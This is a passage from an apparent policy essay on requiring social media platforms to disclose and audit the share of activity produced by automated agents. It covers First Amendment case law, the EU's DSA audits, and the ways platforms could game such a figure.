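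Courts are more lenient about disclosure rules for advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under the *Zauderer* standard, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

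The most relevant test of this standard for platforms is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report every six months whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category, what they did about them and how many people saw them. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

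The trial judge had upheld the requirement under *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The appeals court disagreed. It held that the reports weren't advertisements and that companies had no economic motive to make them. It also held that the reports would force each company to reveal its views on disputed questions, such as whether it regards rhetoric from campus protests as hate speech. Even reporting that it had no definition of hate speech would reveal a position and attract criticism. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could pass it.

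In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions. New York had meanwhile adopted a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act. X sued over it in June 2025, arguing that it repeated the provisions the Ninth Circuit had rejected. New York is in a different federal circuit, so its courts don't have to follow that ruling.

### Whether a bot count is factual and uncontroversial

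A legislature could argue that *Zauderer* covers bot counts, because a bot count is a number about the company's own service and publishing it expresses no opinion about which posts are acceptable. Twitter and Meta have given investors similar figures for years. The Ninth Circuit contrasted California's law with a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" about moderation without mentioning controversial topics, but it did not decide whether requiring such statistics is constitutional. Another appeals court had upheld the Texas requirement, although the Supreme Court later overturned that ruling on other grounds.

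A platform could reply that the number isn't simply a fact. The 5 percent in Example Network's filing could be anything from 3.6 to 10.9 percent, depending partly on how many agents the reviewers miss. The state would also have to define an automated account, so the platform would have to describe its users in the government's terms. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about whether it caused cancer. Researchers also disagree about bots, and people whose accounts a platform had wrongly labelled automated would dispute the label.

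The wording of the duty could answer much of this. It could require a company to report that "our reviewers labelled 450 of 9,000 randomly chosen accounts automated under the following definition" instead of "five percent of our accounts are automated," which is a disputed estimate. The longer statement records something that happened, so it is true even if the reviewers missed half the agents. It would need a note that the definition is the regulator's, so that the company isn't forced to endorse it.

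The items on a reporting form would also carry different legal risks. A state could more easily defend asking whether software published a post, which is a technical question even if it is hard to answer, than asking whether a network of accounts was deceiving the public about politics, which is close to the "foreign political interference" category in the California law. Combining both in one figure for "malicious bots" would put the more defensible item at risk.

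Better wording would probably not satisfy the law professor Eric Goldman. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), he thinks the court should have relied less on the definition of commercial speech and more on the pressure that mandatory disclosures put on publishers' editorial choices. On that view, a platform that must announce a high bot count might delete borderline accounts to lower it, including some that belong to people. The risk is real, but it is smaller if the platform reports a figure from a random sample rather than a count of removals, because deleting accounts that reviewers would have labelled human hardly changes the sample's result.

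A duty that corrects a company's own claims would have the best chance of being upheld. If a platform tells advertisers that it has 100 million users, a rule requiring it to add how many of those accounts its reviewers judged automated would closely resemble the rule in *Zauderer*. The platform chose to make the claim for an economic reason, and the addition prevents a misunderstanding about what it is selling. But such a rule would cover only the share of accounts that are automated, and a platform could avoid it by no longer advertising its size. A general duty to report the automated shares of posts, reactions and views would be more useful to voters but harder to present as a correction to an advertisement.

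Placing the general duty in securities law wouldn't guarantee that courts would uphold it. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies state whether their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The judges considered this statement a moral judgement about the companies rather than a neutral fact.

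If a court applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring platforms to disclose a bot count, the state would have to show that no less restrictive law could achieve its purpose. The state could argue that outsiders can't estimate the share of bots without the platform's records. The platform could answer that the state should instead require it to give researchers access to those records, as the EU does, and let them publish the figure in their own words.

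## Auditing a figure the platform produces itself

Suppose Example Network's reviewers label 450 of 9,000 accounts automated and the company publishes 5 percent. An auditor can confirm that the company drew the accounts at random, that two reviewers looked at each one, and that 450 is 5 percent of 9,000. The company would pass these checks even if its reviewers had missed half of the agents. The fifth premise, that outsiders can check the figure, is therefore easy to meet if they only need to confirm that the platform followed its procedure, but much harder if they must confirm the result.

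Auditors offer two levels of confidence, which they call assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a figure is free of material misstatement (an error large enough to change a reasonable reader's decision). For limited assurance, they do less, mainly questioning managers and looking for numbers that seem out of line, and they state only that they found nothing to suggest such an error. Listed American companies get reasonable assurance on their annual accounts and a lighter review of their quarterly ones. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability. Assurance at either level covers only the claim the auditor examined, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance that a platform followed its labelling rules without giving any assurance that the labels are right.

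### EY's examination of Meta's figures

In May 2022 the accounting firm EY reported on Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021, which put fake accounts at 5 percent of Facebook's monthly users. In an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY gave reasonable assurance that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated the metrics accurately. Sarang, a Meta programme manager, adds in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, recalculated figures and had access to dozens of employees.

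The controls on arithmetic were strict. Meta (2022) describes calculating each metric at least twice, by separate routes, and investigating any difference above 0.1 percent, or 0.005 percentage points on a share of 5 percent. But EY expressed no opinion on how Meta identified and labelled violations, and it did not examine the appendix in which Meta explains its methods. Readers could trust that Meta had added up its labels correctly, but reviewers' errors in the labels themselves could have been a thousand times larger than the smallest calculation error Meta looked for.

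An earlier group of outside experts did consider the accuracy of the labels. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), they found the company's checks on its reviewers well designed "if executed as described". They judged the design without confirming that Facebook followed it, and EY later left labelling out of its opinion. Sarang wrote that "no company should grade its own homework", but Meta still chose the auditor, wrote the definitions and supplied the labels.

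### The Media Rating Council

The Media Rating Council (MRC) is an American industry body that accredits companies that measure audiences for advertisers. Broadcasters and advertisers set it up in the 1960s, after congressional hearings exposed unreliable radio and television ratings. A company seeking accreditation discloses its methods, an independent accounting firm tests them against the council's standards, and a committee of council members reviews the results.

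The Media Rating Council's rules on invalid traffic are advertising's closest equivalent to a standard for counting automated traffic. General invalid traffic includes declared web crawlers and requests from known data centres, which a company can remove with lists and simple rules. Sophisticated invalid traffic includes hijacked devices and bots that imitate people, and finding it takes more data and human analysis. Accredited companies must filter out general invalid traffic, while the rules on sophisticated traffic depend on what a company measures. Companies also report totals before and after filtering, as platforms would need to do with detected agents.

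Accreditation shows that a company filters traffic acceptably, but it doesn't come with a published estimate of how much invalid traffic got through. The detailed audit reports are confidential. Because the rules apply to advertisements, they would miss an agent that posts political comments and never loads an ad.

The council does act against large companies. In 2021 it suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after finding that Nielsen had undercounted viewers during the pandemic. Television networks, which lose advertising revenue when viewers go uncounted, had complained. Nielsen regained the accreditation in 2023. A platform that undercounts bots, by contrast, benefits from the error because its human audience looks larger, and the advertisers who lose by it have no second count to compare with the platform's.

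### The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance. Nineteen companies published the first reports in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the auditors of the social media platforms: EY for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG for TikTok, Deloitte for LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting for X.

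These auditors have no figure to check for the share of activity that is automated, but they do examine whether platforms meet two related duties, to publish user numbers and to assess the risk of automated exploitation. EY inspected YouTube's written reasoning for its risk assessment and concluded that the company had properly assessed the influence of intentional manipulation. Holznagel thinks EY checked steps in a process rather than forming its own view of the risks.

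#### X's two auditors

FTI was stricter. It found that X had not shown that its risk assessments were robust, and it gave negative conclusions on X's duties to assess and reduce risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that no other auditor did so in the first round. X (2024) reports fixing some smaller faults, such as an error in the web form EU authorities use to contact it. X declined to carry out the recommendations on risk, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round.

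BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 obligations between August 2024 and June 2025. BDO reached a positive conclusion, sometimes with comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, X reported no relevant events, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them, so it gave a negative opinion overall. Those ten include the duties most relevant to bots, which are to assess and reduce systemic risks and to give researchers access to public data. The duty to publish user numbers, which doesn't extend to bots, was among the 51.

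BDO said it couldn't design adequate tests because it had not seen the evidence or criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. EY and KPMG had given similar reasons in the first round, and an industry group to which all three firms belong recommends that auditors decline to reach a conclusion in such cases. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act. He points out that EY itself reported full cooperation from Meta, and that FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The practice would be especially damaging for an automated share, since auditors would stop giving conclusions as soon as a regulator began to doubt the figure.

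#### Whose benchmarks

BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the law and "developing benchmarks, as needed". EY's contract with Meta likewise ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. According to Holznagel, EY copied the text of the act into its report as the audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. This showed readers that Facebook takes "timely" handling of complaints to mean 72 hours, but not whether EY considered that acceptable.

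The EU's audit rules partly support the auditors, because the rules base the audit criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses. Holznagel replies that this can only refer to metrics compatible with the act, since otherwise auditors would test compliance with the platform's reading of the law. He accepts that auditors who interpret the act themselves will sometimes disagree, and regards this as an advantage. An automated share has to be measured more uniformly than that, so the regulator would have to define it.

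Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors used inconsistent methods and did little technical testing. Auditors inspected documents, interviewed staff and repeated individual procedures. These techniques suit accounting systems, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but algorithms respond to users and change often. Platforms' explanations can also be wrong. The paper cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users, but warn that rigid standards may not fit different services.

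#### The second and third rounds

KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 percent between the first and second rounds of audits, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. The change is hard to interpret. Platforms may have complied better, but X had also replaced the auditor that gave it its worst results with one that withheld judgement on the same duties.

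The third round was still arriving in December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, so some auditors do repeat unwelcome findings. TikTok reported in its risk assessment that 75.7 million videos were labelled as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. An auditor could confirm all of those labels without learning what share of AI videos TikTok had missed.

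Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the audits also cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, starting with this round. The Code's estimates of manipulative posts and views may be the first figures resembling a share of automated activity that auditors have to examine.

In January 2026 the European Commission opened a further investigation of X that extends to its auditing obligations, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also made an external audit part of X's action plan. X must carry out that auditor's recommendations in full, unlike FTI's, which it set aside.

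### An audit programme for the automated share

An auditor of Example Network's filing would have to do more than EY did for Meta. The table sets out seven steps.

| Step | Data needed | Privacy problem | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sampling frame with server logs | The list of active accounts and the logs for a few random days | Logs show when and from where people connect | Accounting firm, working on the platform's computers |
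| Relabel a random subsample blind | Posts, login records and device data for each account | Reviewers may learn who runs an anonymous account | Vetted researchers, or specialists hired by the accounting firm |
| Measure agreement | Both sets of labels | Little, if the auditor removes account names | Accounting firm |
| Rerun the calculation | Labels, weights and program code | Little | Accounting firm |
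| Plant known agents without notice | Access to the reviewers' queue | Users may talk to a planted agent, which then holds their replies | Regulator, with researchers who build the agents |
| Review changes of definition | Every version of the labelling rules, and one sample labelled under both old and new rules | The same as for relabelling, but for one sample | Accounting firm and regulator |
| State an error range | Results of the other steps | None | Accounting firm, with a statistician |

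To check the sampling frame, the auditor could draw 1,000 active accounts from the server logs and look for each in the platform's list. If the platform had left 4 million detected agents off a list that should contain 100 million accounts, about 40 of the 1,000 would be missing. Even if only 0.3 percent of accounts were missing, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The platform also produces the logs, so the auditor should log in from its own accounts and check that those visits appear in them.

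For the relabelling, suppose the auditor picks 900 of the 9,000 accounts at random. The platform labelled 45 of these automated and 855 human. New reviewers, who can't see those labels, judge 3 of the 45 to be human and 9 of the 855 to be automated. The two teams agree on 98.7 percent of accounts, with a kappa of 0.87, which looks excellent. But the new reviewers count 51 automated accounts rather than 45, or 5.7 percent of the sample instead of 5 percent.

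The direction of the disagreements matters more than the rate of agreement. Even if both teams were equally inclined to call accounts automated, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15 percent of the time. This result alone therefore doesn't prove that the platform's labels are biased, though a split of 90 to 30 across the whole sample would. An auditor could relabel 900 accounts first, which takes a tenth of the work of relabelling all 9,000, and continue if the disagreements leaned one way.

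Both teams must see the same evidence, so the platform would have to preserve the records of sampled accounts, including accounts it deletes before the audit. Those records could be sensitive, especially for dissidents who post anonymously. The platform could remove names and phone numbers, keep the records on a system that reviewers can't copy from, and delete them once the audit ends. Reviewers wouldn't need private messages. Public posts can still identify someone, so these safeguards reduce the risk without removing it. A government agency shouldn't do the relabelling, because it could learn who runs accounts that criticise the government.

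Relabelling can't reveal agents that fool both teams, so the auditor also needs to plant accounts. If a regulator created 200 agents among 100 million accounts, a random sample of 9,000 would almost certainly include none of them. The auditor must therefore slip them into the reviewers' queue and remove them before calculating the share. If the reviewers recognise 100 of the 200, their sensitivity to this kind of agent is 50 percent, with a margin of about 7 points. Assuming no false flags, a reviewed share of 5 percent then implies a true share of between 8.8 and 11.6 percent for agents of that kind. As with the accounts that StratCom bought, the result applies only to agents like those in the test.

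Platforms' rules forbid most fake accounts, so the law would have to protect the testers. Germany offers some precedent. Holznagel notes that testers there sent platforms many complaints under an earlier law on illegal content and watched how the platforms responded. Planted agents that argue with strangers would be more realistic than ones that talk only to each other, but they would deceive people. A cautious regulator would probably accept less realistic agents, even though the result would be less certain.

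The auditor could then give different levels of assurance on the two ends of Example Network's range, 3.6 to 10.9 percent. Tests on many known human accounts could support reasonable assurance on the lower end. The upper end assumes that reviewers recognise at least half of agents, and there the auditor could give something closer to limited assurance, stating only that its planted-account tests had not contradicted the assumption.

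The fifth premise holds for the sample, the arithmetic and most of the labels. For the agents that reviewers miss, outsiders can test the platform's assumption but can't prove it. Some checks need no private access. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed the published DSA transparency reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found that data quality varied between them. A similar analysis could show whether a platform's filings contradict each other.

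### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to avoid conclusions that might lose them the client. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the power to hire auditors, and created a board to inspect auditors' work.

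A formally independent auditor may still not be sceptical enough. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian banks turned out to be missing. EY had audited it for years and had relied on documents from a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. An auditor checking a platform's reported share of automated accounts would make the same mistake if it accepted a file of sampled accounts from the platform instead of drawing the sample itself. Albert reports that the British audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

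Changing who pays auditors can change what they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The repeated measurements were part of the design, and blind relabelling could provide the same check for bots.

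The EU already charges very large platforms a supervision fee, so a levy to pay auditors would be a small legal change. If a regulator assigned a new auditor every year, each firm would need time to learn the platform's systems. Meta promised its independent assessment in August 2020 and published it in May 2022. The regulator could instead assign one firm for several years and forbid the platform to dismiss it.

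If platforms keep the right to choose their auditors, the law could at least extend to them the American rule that makes listed companies promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements over accounting or the audit. Under such a rule, X would have had to disclose its disagreements with FTI when it hired BDO.

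## How platforms could game the figure

The sixth premise is that regulators and auditors can contain gaming. The usual reason for doubt is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it to steer the economy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If nobody gains from a low automated share, a fall in the share probably means that there are fewer agents. But once advertising sales depend on the share, managers have reason to lower it in the easiest way, which may not be to remove agents.

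A platform could lower its reported figure in at least five ways that cost less than reducing automated activity. It could narrow the definition, report in a unit that makes the figure look smaller, purge accounts just before the count, spend less on detection, or move activity to a product that the rule doesn't cover.

### Narrowing the definition

If the rule counts a post as human when a person opened the draft before it was published, a platform could make its scheduling tool display each draft for a second while the account owner is logged in. Millions of automated posts would then be counted as human.

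American manufacturers have reclassified toxic waste in a similar way. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, under which factories report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe "paper changes" in these reports. A factory might call a process on-site recycling one year and in-process recovery the next, and it had to report only the recycling. One study they cite attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to paper changes.

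A definition can also be too narrow without anyone manipulating it. In 2024 Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke the company's rules. A Meta presentation described the others as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to Reuters articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

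Reclassification is easier to spot if platforms must account for every sampled post on the form. If the automated share of posts falls from 12 to 8 percent while the share listed as drafts approved by a person rises from 3 to 7 percent, a reader can see that four percentage points have moved from one line to another and ask why.

### Choosing the flattering unit

If platforms may choose the unit, they will tend to choose the one that gives the lowest automated share. The platform in the earlier worked example could report that 5 percent of its accounts are automated and omit that 34.5 percent of its posts are.

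Meta's public statements about scam advertising show how much the choice of unit matters. According to Reuters, Meta estimated internally in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and declined to provide a newer one. He said instead that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Neither number shows what share of Meta's ads or revenue comes from scams. User reports can also fall because people give up on reporting, and Meta's own safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

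A law can stop platforms from choosing their own units by specifying which to use, but it may specify the wrong ones. The Toxics Release Inventory counted pounds without adjusting for toxicity, so it gave companies no reason to cut the most dangerous chemicals first. A bot rule that counted only accounts would give platforms no reason to act first on the agents that reach the most people.

### Purging accounts just before the count

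A platform could run its strictest filters in the last days of a quarter, count its accounts, and then relax the filters while bot operators open new accounts. Suppose 10 percent of accounts are automated on each of the first 90 days of a 91-day quarter, and 2 percent on the last day. A count on the last day gives 2 percent, while a daily average gives 9.9 percent.

Banks do something similar at the end of the year. International rules require the largest banks to hold extra capital according to a score for how much damage their failure would cause, and the score uses year-end data. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared banks close to a threshold in the score with other banks. Those close to a threshold gain most from a small reduction in their score. The two groups behaved similarly before the rules took effect in 2016, but afterwards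 the banks near a threshold cut their year-end holdings of certain derivatives significantly more than the others. The researchers attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts to the rules, a reduction of some €30 trillion in face value.

The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* disputes this for the big American banks it represents, finding no clear case of systematic window-dressing in data from 2018 to 2023. The Basel Committee, which sets the rules, has still proposed that banks report annual averages, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

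Averaging helps only if the platform can't predict which days will count. Some American air monitors run once every six days on a published schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the days between. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the sample days at random after the quarter has ended, provided the platform has to keep records for every day.

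### Spending less on detection

Suppose automated agents run 10 percent of a platform's accounts. The platform would report 8 percent if it used a careful method that catches 80 percent of agents, and 3 percent if it used a careless one that catches 30 percent. Neither method mistakes people for agents. Each percentage point reported costs the platform $50 million in lost revenue, and the careful method costs $20 million more to run.

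| | Careful method | Careless method |
|---|---|---|
| Share the platform finds | 8% | 3% |
| Lost revenue | $400 million | $150 million |
| Extra cost of care | $20 million | 0 |
| **Total cost if it reports what it finds** | **$420 million** | **$150 million** |
| Share after dividing by sensitivity | 10% | 10% |
| **Total cost if it reports the corrected share** | **$520 million** | **$500 million** |

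If a rule accepts whatever figure a platform finds, measuring honestly costs the platform $270 million more than measuring carelessly. The platform can avoid that cost without falsifying anything by not approving the budget for better measurement. Zatko alleged that Twitter's managers similarly avoided measuring bots properly.

If the rule makes the platform divide by a sensitivity that someone else has measured, both methods give 10 percent, and the platform no longer gains by choosing the careless one. The careful method still costs $20 million more, so the platform has no financial reason to choose it. It would have one if it had to use the upper end of its range as the headline figure. Suppose a tester plants 200 agents to measure sensitivity. Counting only the sampling error in that test, the upper end is about 10.7 percent for the careful method and 12.7 percent for the careless one,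 because the relative error is larger when sensitivity is low. At $50 million a point, the total cost is then about $557 million for the careful method and $634 million for the careless one.

The sums in the example are invented, but Meta has made similar calculations about advertisers. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta estimated in internal documents that verifying every advertiser would cost roughly $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by blocking advertisers. According to another document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025, or about $135 million. Meta says that figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

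Air pollution monitoring offers a parallel in which measurement itself stops. American states monitor their own compliance with federal air standards, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a monitor in Jersey City that went offline for 13 days in September 2013, just as lane closures at a nearby bridge caused huge traffic jams. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction. Over seven years, however, the monitor's sampling rate was 33 percent lower on days when officials had issued a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the researchers found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might be doing maintenance before the pollution arrived, but the researchers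 think this doesn't fit the data.

Their remedy is to fill the gaps with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites, so that a missing reading no longer counts as an average one. A bot rule could treat missing evidence similarly. If a platform could not produce login records for 300 of 9,000 sampled accounts, the upper end of its range would count all 300 as automated.

#### What the correction depends on

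Like every planted-account test, dividing by sensitivity has a weakness. If the planted agents are easier to catch than real ones, the corrected share is too low, and a platform can again benefit from careless detection. Platforms therefore have reason to learn what the tester's agents look like. Meta discovered that Japanese regulators were judging it by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its staff identified the most common searches, repeated them and deleted the scam ads that came up, according to the documents in Carrier Management. After a few months they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. Meta replied that the practice was not misleading because it had deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But the searches became a poor test of how many scam ads remained, because Meta had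 concentrated its deletions on the ads regulators were likely to find. Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

A regulator could vary its planted agents every quarter and imitate agents that investigators have recently exposed. It would also need testers whom the platform cannot influence. China moved its air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms that the central government chose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms monitoring them. After such purchases, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 percent while satellite measurements did not change, according to the paper's slides. A ban on other business between a platform and its testers would address this risk.

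The sixth premise therefore depends partly on the same assumption as the upper end of the platform's range. A regulator can set the definition, units and dates by rule, but it can remove the reward for weak detection only to the extent that the agents it plants behave like those that remain undetected.

### Moving activity outside the rule

A platform could host its AI characters in a companion app below the size threshold, then show their posts in the main feed. If the rule counts only posts written on the main service, the figure would omit the characters' posts. The share of views by people would still include them if the rule covers everything people see in the feed, wherever it was written.

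The Toxics Release Inventory had this gap too, since a factory could lower its reported releases by switching to an unlisted toxic chemical. A rule that applies in only one country can leave another gap. After Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers, Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. An internal document noted that "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move as well. In Meta's tests, verification reduced scam ads by as much as 29 percent where it applied.

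A platform facing a bot rule in one country could similarly concentrate its detection there. The national figure would be accurate, and people in that country would benefit, but it would be a poor guide to the platform elsewhere. A worldwide figure beside the national one would show the difference. Parliaments can demand the worldwide figure from a company that does business in their country, though checking it would require records from abroad.

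### Counting people as bots

A platform can also lower its figure by suspending people along with agents. The earlier classifier catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of people. If a platform with 95 million people and 5 million agents suspends every account the classifier flags, it removes 4 million agents and 4.75 million people. It can then accurately report that its automated share fell from 5 to 1.1 percent.

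Meta makes the opposite choice with advertisers, banning them only if its systems are at least 95 percent certain of fraud. This protects honest businesses but lets many probable scammers stay. A rule that punishes platforms only for the agents they miss would push them to lower such thresholds. To offset this pressure, platforms could have reviewers check a random sample of suspended accounts and publish the share that belonged to people, which would be 54 percent in the example.

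Some platforms might also want a high figure, at least for particular subjects. If users are protesting against a price rise or a government, calling them bots is an easy way to dismiss them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that falsely calling real people bots can discredit them, and that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts that are hard to distinguish from coordination by software. Detection software could even make such a claim look scientific. In the pandemic debate about masks, Botometer flagged bots where human labellers found none.

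A random sample of the whole service is hard to game because reviewers apply the same rules to every account. The risk is in claims about automated activity around one topic or movement. The law could require any such claim to meet the standard of the quarterly figure, with its own random sample, error range and audit. This would restrain platforms, but not politicians who make such claims without data.

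### Whether to protect a high but honest figure

A platform that reports 10 percent after years of reporting 5 gives advertisers and investors a reason to sue. After Reuters published Meta's scam estimate, two American senators urged the SEC and the FTC to investigate, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing the reporting. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer never to make such an estimate.

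A safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, would reduce this fear. American securities law has had one since 1995 for forecasts that come with adequate warnings. It wouldn't cover a platform's automated share for the past quarter, which isn't a forecast. A legislature could extend the idea so that nobody may sue a platform merely because a figure it produced under the official standard is high, or higher than an earlier one.

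The objection to a broad safe harbour is that advertisers who paid for bot-generated impressions would lose their remedy. Chopra argues that a platform probably already violates the federal ban on deceptive practices if it gives advertisers false or unsubstantiated figures, for example because bots generated many of the impressions. Under a broad safe harbour, such a platform could admit this and keep the advertisers' money. Penalties may already be too small to deter. According to an internal document from 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. According to another, it expected fines of up to $1 billion in total. Stone disputed the documents' suggestion that Meta should act only when regulators force it to.

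The EPA's audit policy could serve as a model for a compromise. When a company discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine but still recover what the company gained by breaking the law. Under a similar rule, a platform that raised its figure from 5 to 10 percent would escape punishment for an honest underestimate but would have to refund advertisers for ads shown only to software. It would get no protection if its files showed that it had known the higher figure all along.

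Even a generous safe harbour would leave most of the incentive in the worked example in place, because the $50 million per percentage point is revenue lost when customers leave, and the law cannot make them stay.

### What happened under other disclosure rules

Makofske, an economist at Murray State University, lists studies in which disclosure improved drinking water, worker safety and companies' environmental ratings, but warns that disclosure also encourages manipulation by making the reported results matter more. Three well-studied cases show how hard it can be to tell whether conduct changed or only the reporting did.

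Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent, and officials in many other places cited this result when they adopted their own grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data from five years to 26. It found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and that admissions fell as the outbreak receded. The original method produced the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

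In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the decline relative to the rest of California but acknowledged that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. A fall in the automated share after a disclosure law could mislead in the same way if a large bot network collapsed that year. Comparing platforms covered by the law with similar ones outside it would help, if someone had measured both before the law took effect.

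Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania made providers more selective about their patients. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. Just as a surgeon can improve a report card by turning away risky patients, a platform could improve its figure by refusing new users who merely resemble bots, such as people who hide their location for safety.

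Reported toxic releases in the United States fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, but Graham and Miller think disclosure caused only part of the drop. Some of the drop was just on paper, and some came from new air-quality rules and changes at individual factories. Three pulp and paper mills, for example, accounted for 40 percent of the drop in discharges to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because of weak demand, and the third had installed pollution controls under an agreement with the EPA. But some of the change was real, and releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell faster than the total in the late 1990s.

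The inventory's clearest effect came from its first totals. In 1985 a congressman, Henry Waxman, had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and by his account companies dismissed the number as paranoia. The companies' own first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller credit those totals with adding momentum to the stricter Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Companies had not expected the sum to be so large, and they had not yet had years to learn which processes they could rename to report less.

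## Whether the share tracks manipulation

The first totals from the Toxics Release Inventory mattered because every pound in them was a toxic chemical, whereas the automated share of platform activity includes both storm warnings and covert political messages. The seventh premise is that the public can still learn about AI-driven manipulation from this share, which requires the share to rise and fall at least roughly with manipulation.

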